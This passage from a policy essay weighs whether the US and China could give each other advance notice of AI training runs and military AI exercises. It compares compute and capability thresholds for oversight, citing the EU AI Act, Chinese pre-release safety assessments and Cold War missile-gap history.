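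The 2023 rule applied before or during training and depended on the amount of computing, while the 2026 framework applies shortly before release and depends on what the model can do. Computing is easier to measure in advance, but it is a crude guide to danger because a smaller model may be better at hacking than a larger one. Capability is a more direct measure of danger, but a framework tied to release can miss models that stay inside the company, and this one would not have covered the research model behind most of the damage in July.

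The European Union still uses a computing threshold. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or of learning that it will do so. China requires safety assessments before companies offer many AI services to the public, so the Chinese government probably knows more than the US government about upcoming domestic releases, though not necessarily about research models.

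The United States and China have so far discussed sharing methods, which is easier than announcing specific tests. Besides the exchange on testing models before release, Bessent mentioned sharing best practices for keeping human judgement "firmly in command" in his November speech, according to The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026). Such an exchange could help Chinese and American testers build better barriers, but it would not tell either government that a risky test was about to begin.

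### Would notice feed a race?

Critics could object that announcing progress encourages a rival to speed up. If the Chinese government learned that an American company was about to train a much larger model, it might give its own developers more chips and press them to spend less time on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found some support for this worry in a 2013 mathematical model of a race to build AI, in which the danger grew as teams learned more about each other's capabilities.

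American leaders describe AI as a contest they must win. Lonergan recalls Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reports Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won. The fear of losing ground has affected even notice to Washington. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* recounts that Trump withdrew an earlier version of the June order amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness. He would presumably find notice to Beijing harder to accept.

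The usual reply is that secrecy can also feed a race, because governments that cannot see a rival's progress may assume the worst. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had helped show that it had only a few. The United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, so better information did not end the race.

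Each government also gets something in return for giving notice. Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Washington to take part, but it could make Beijing wary of saying much.

The objection seems strong enough to rule out notice of training runs for now. Those notices would reveal how fast a rival was progressing and do almost nothing to prevent a misunderstanding. Notices of military exercises can avoid this problem by omitting the systems' capabilities, much as notices under the 1988 launch agreement omit the missile type and number of warheads. For example, Chinese commanders would need to know where American drones will be flying autonomously next week, but not which AI model is controlling them.
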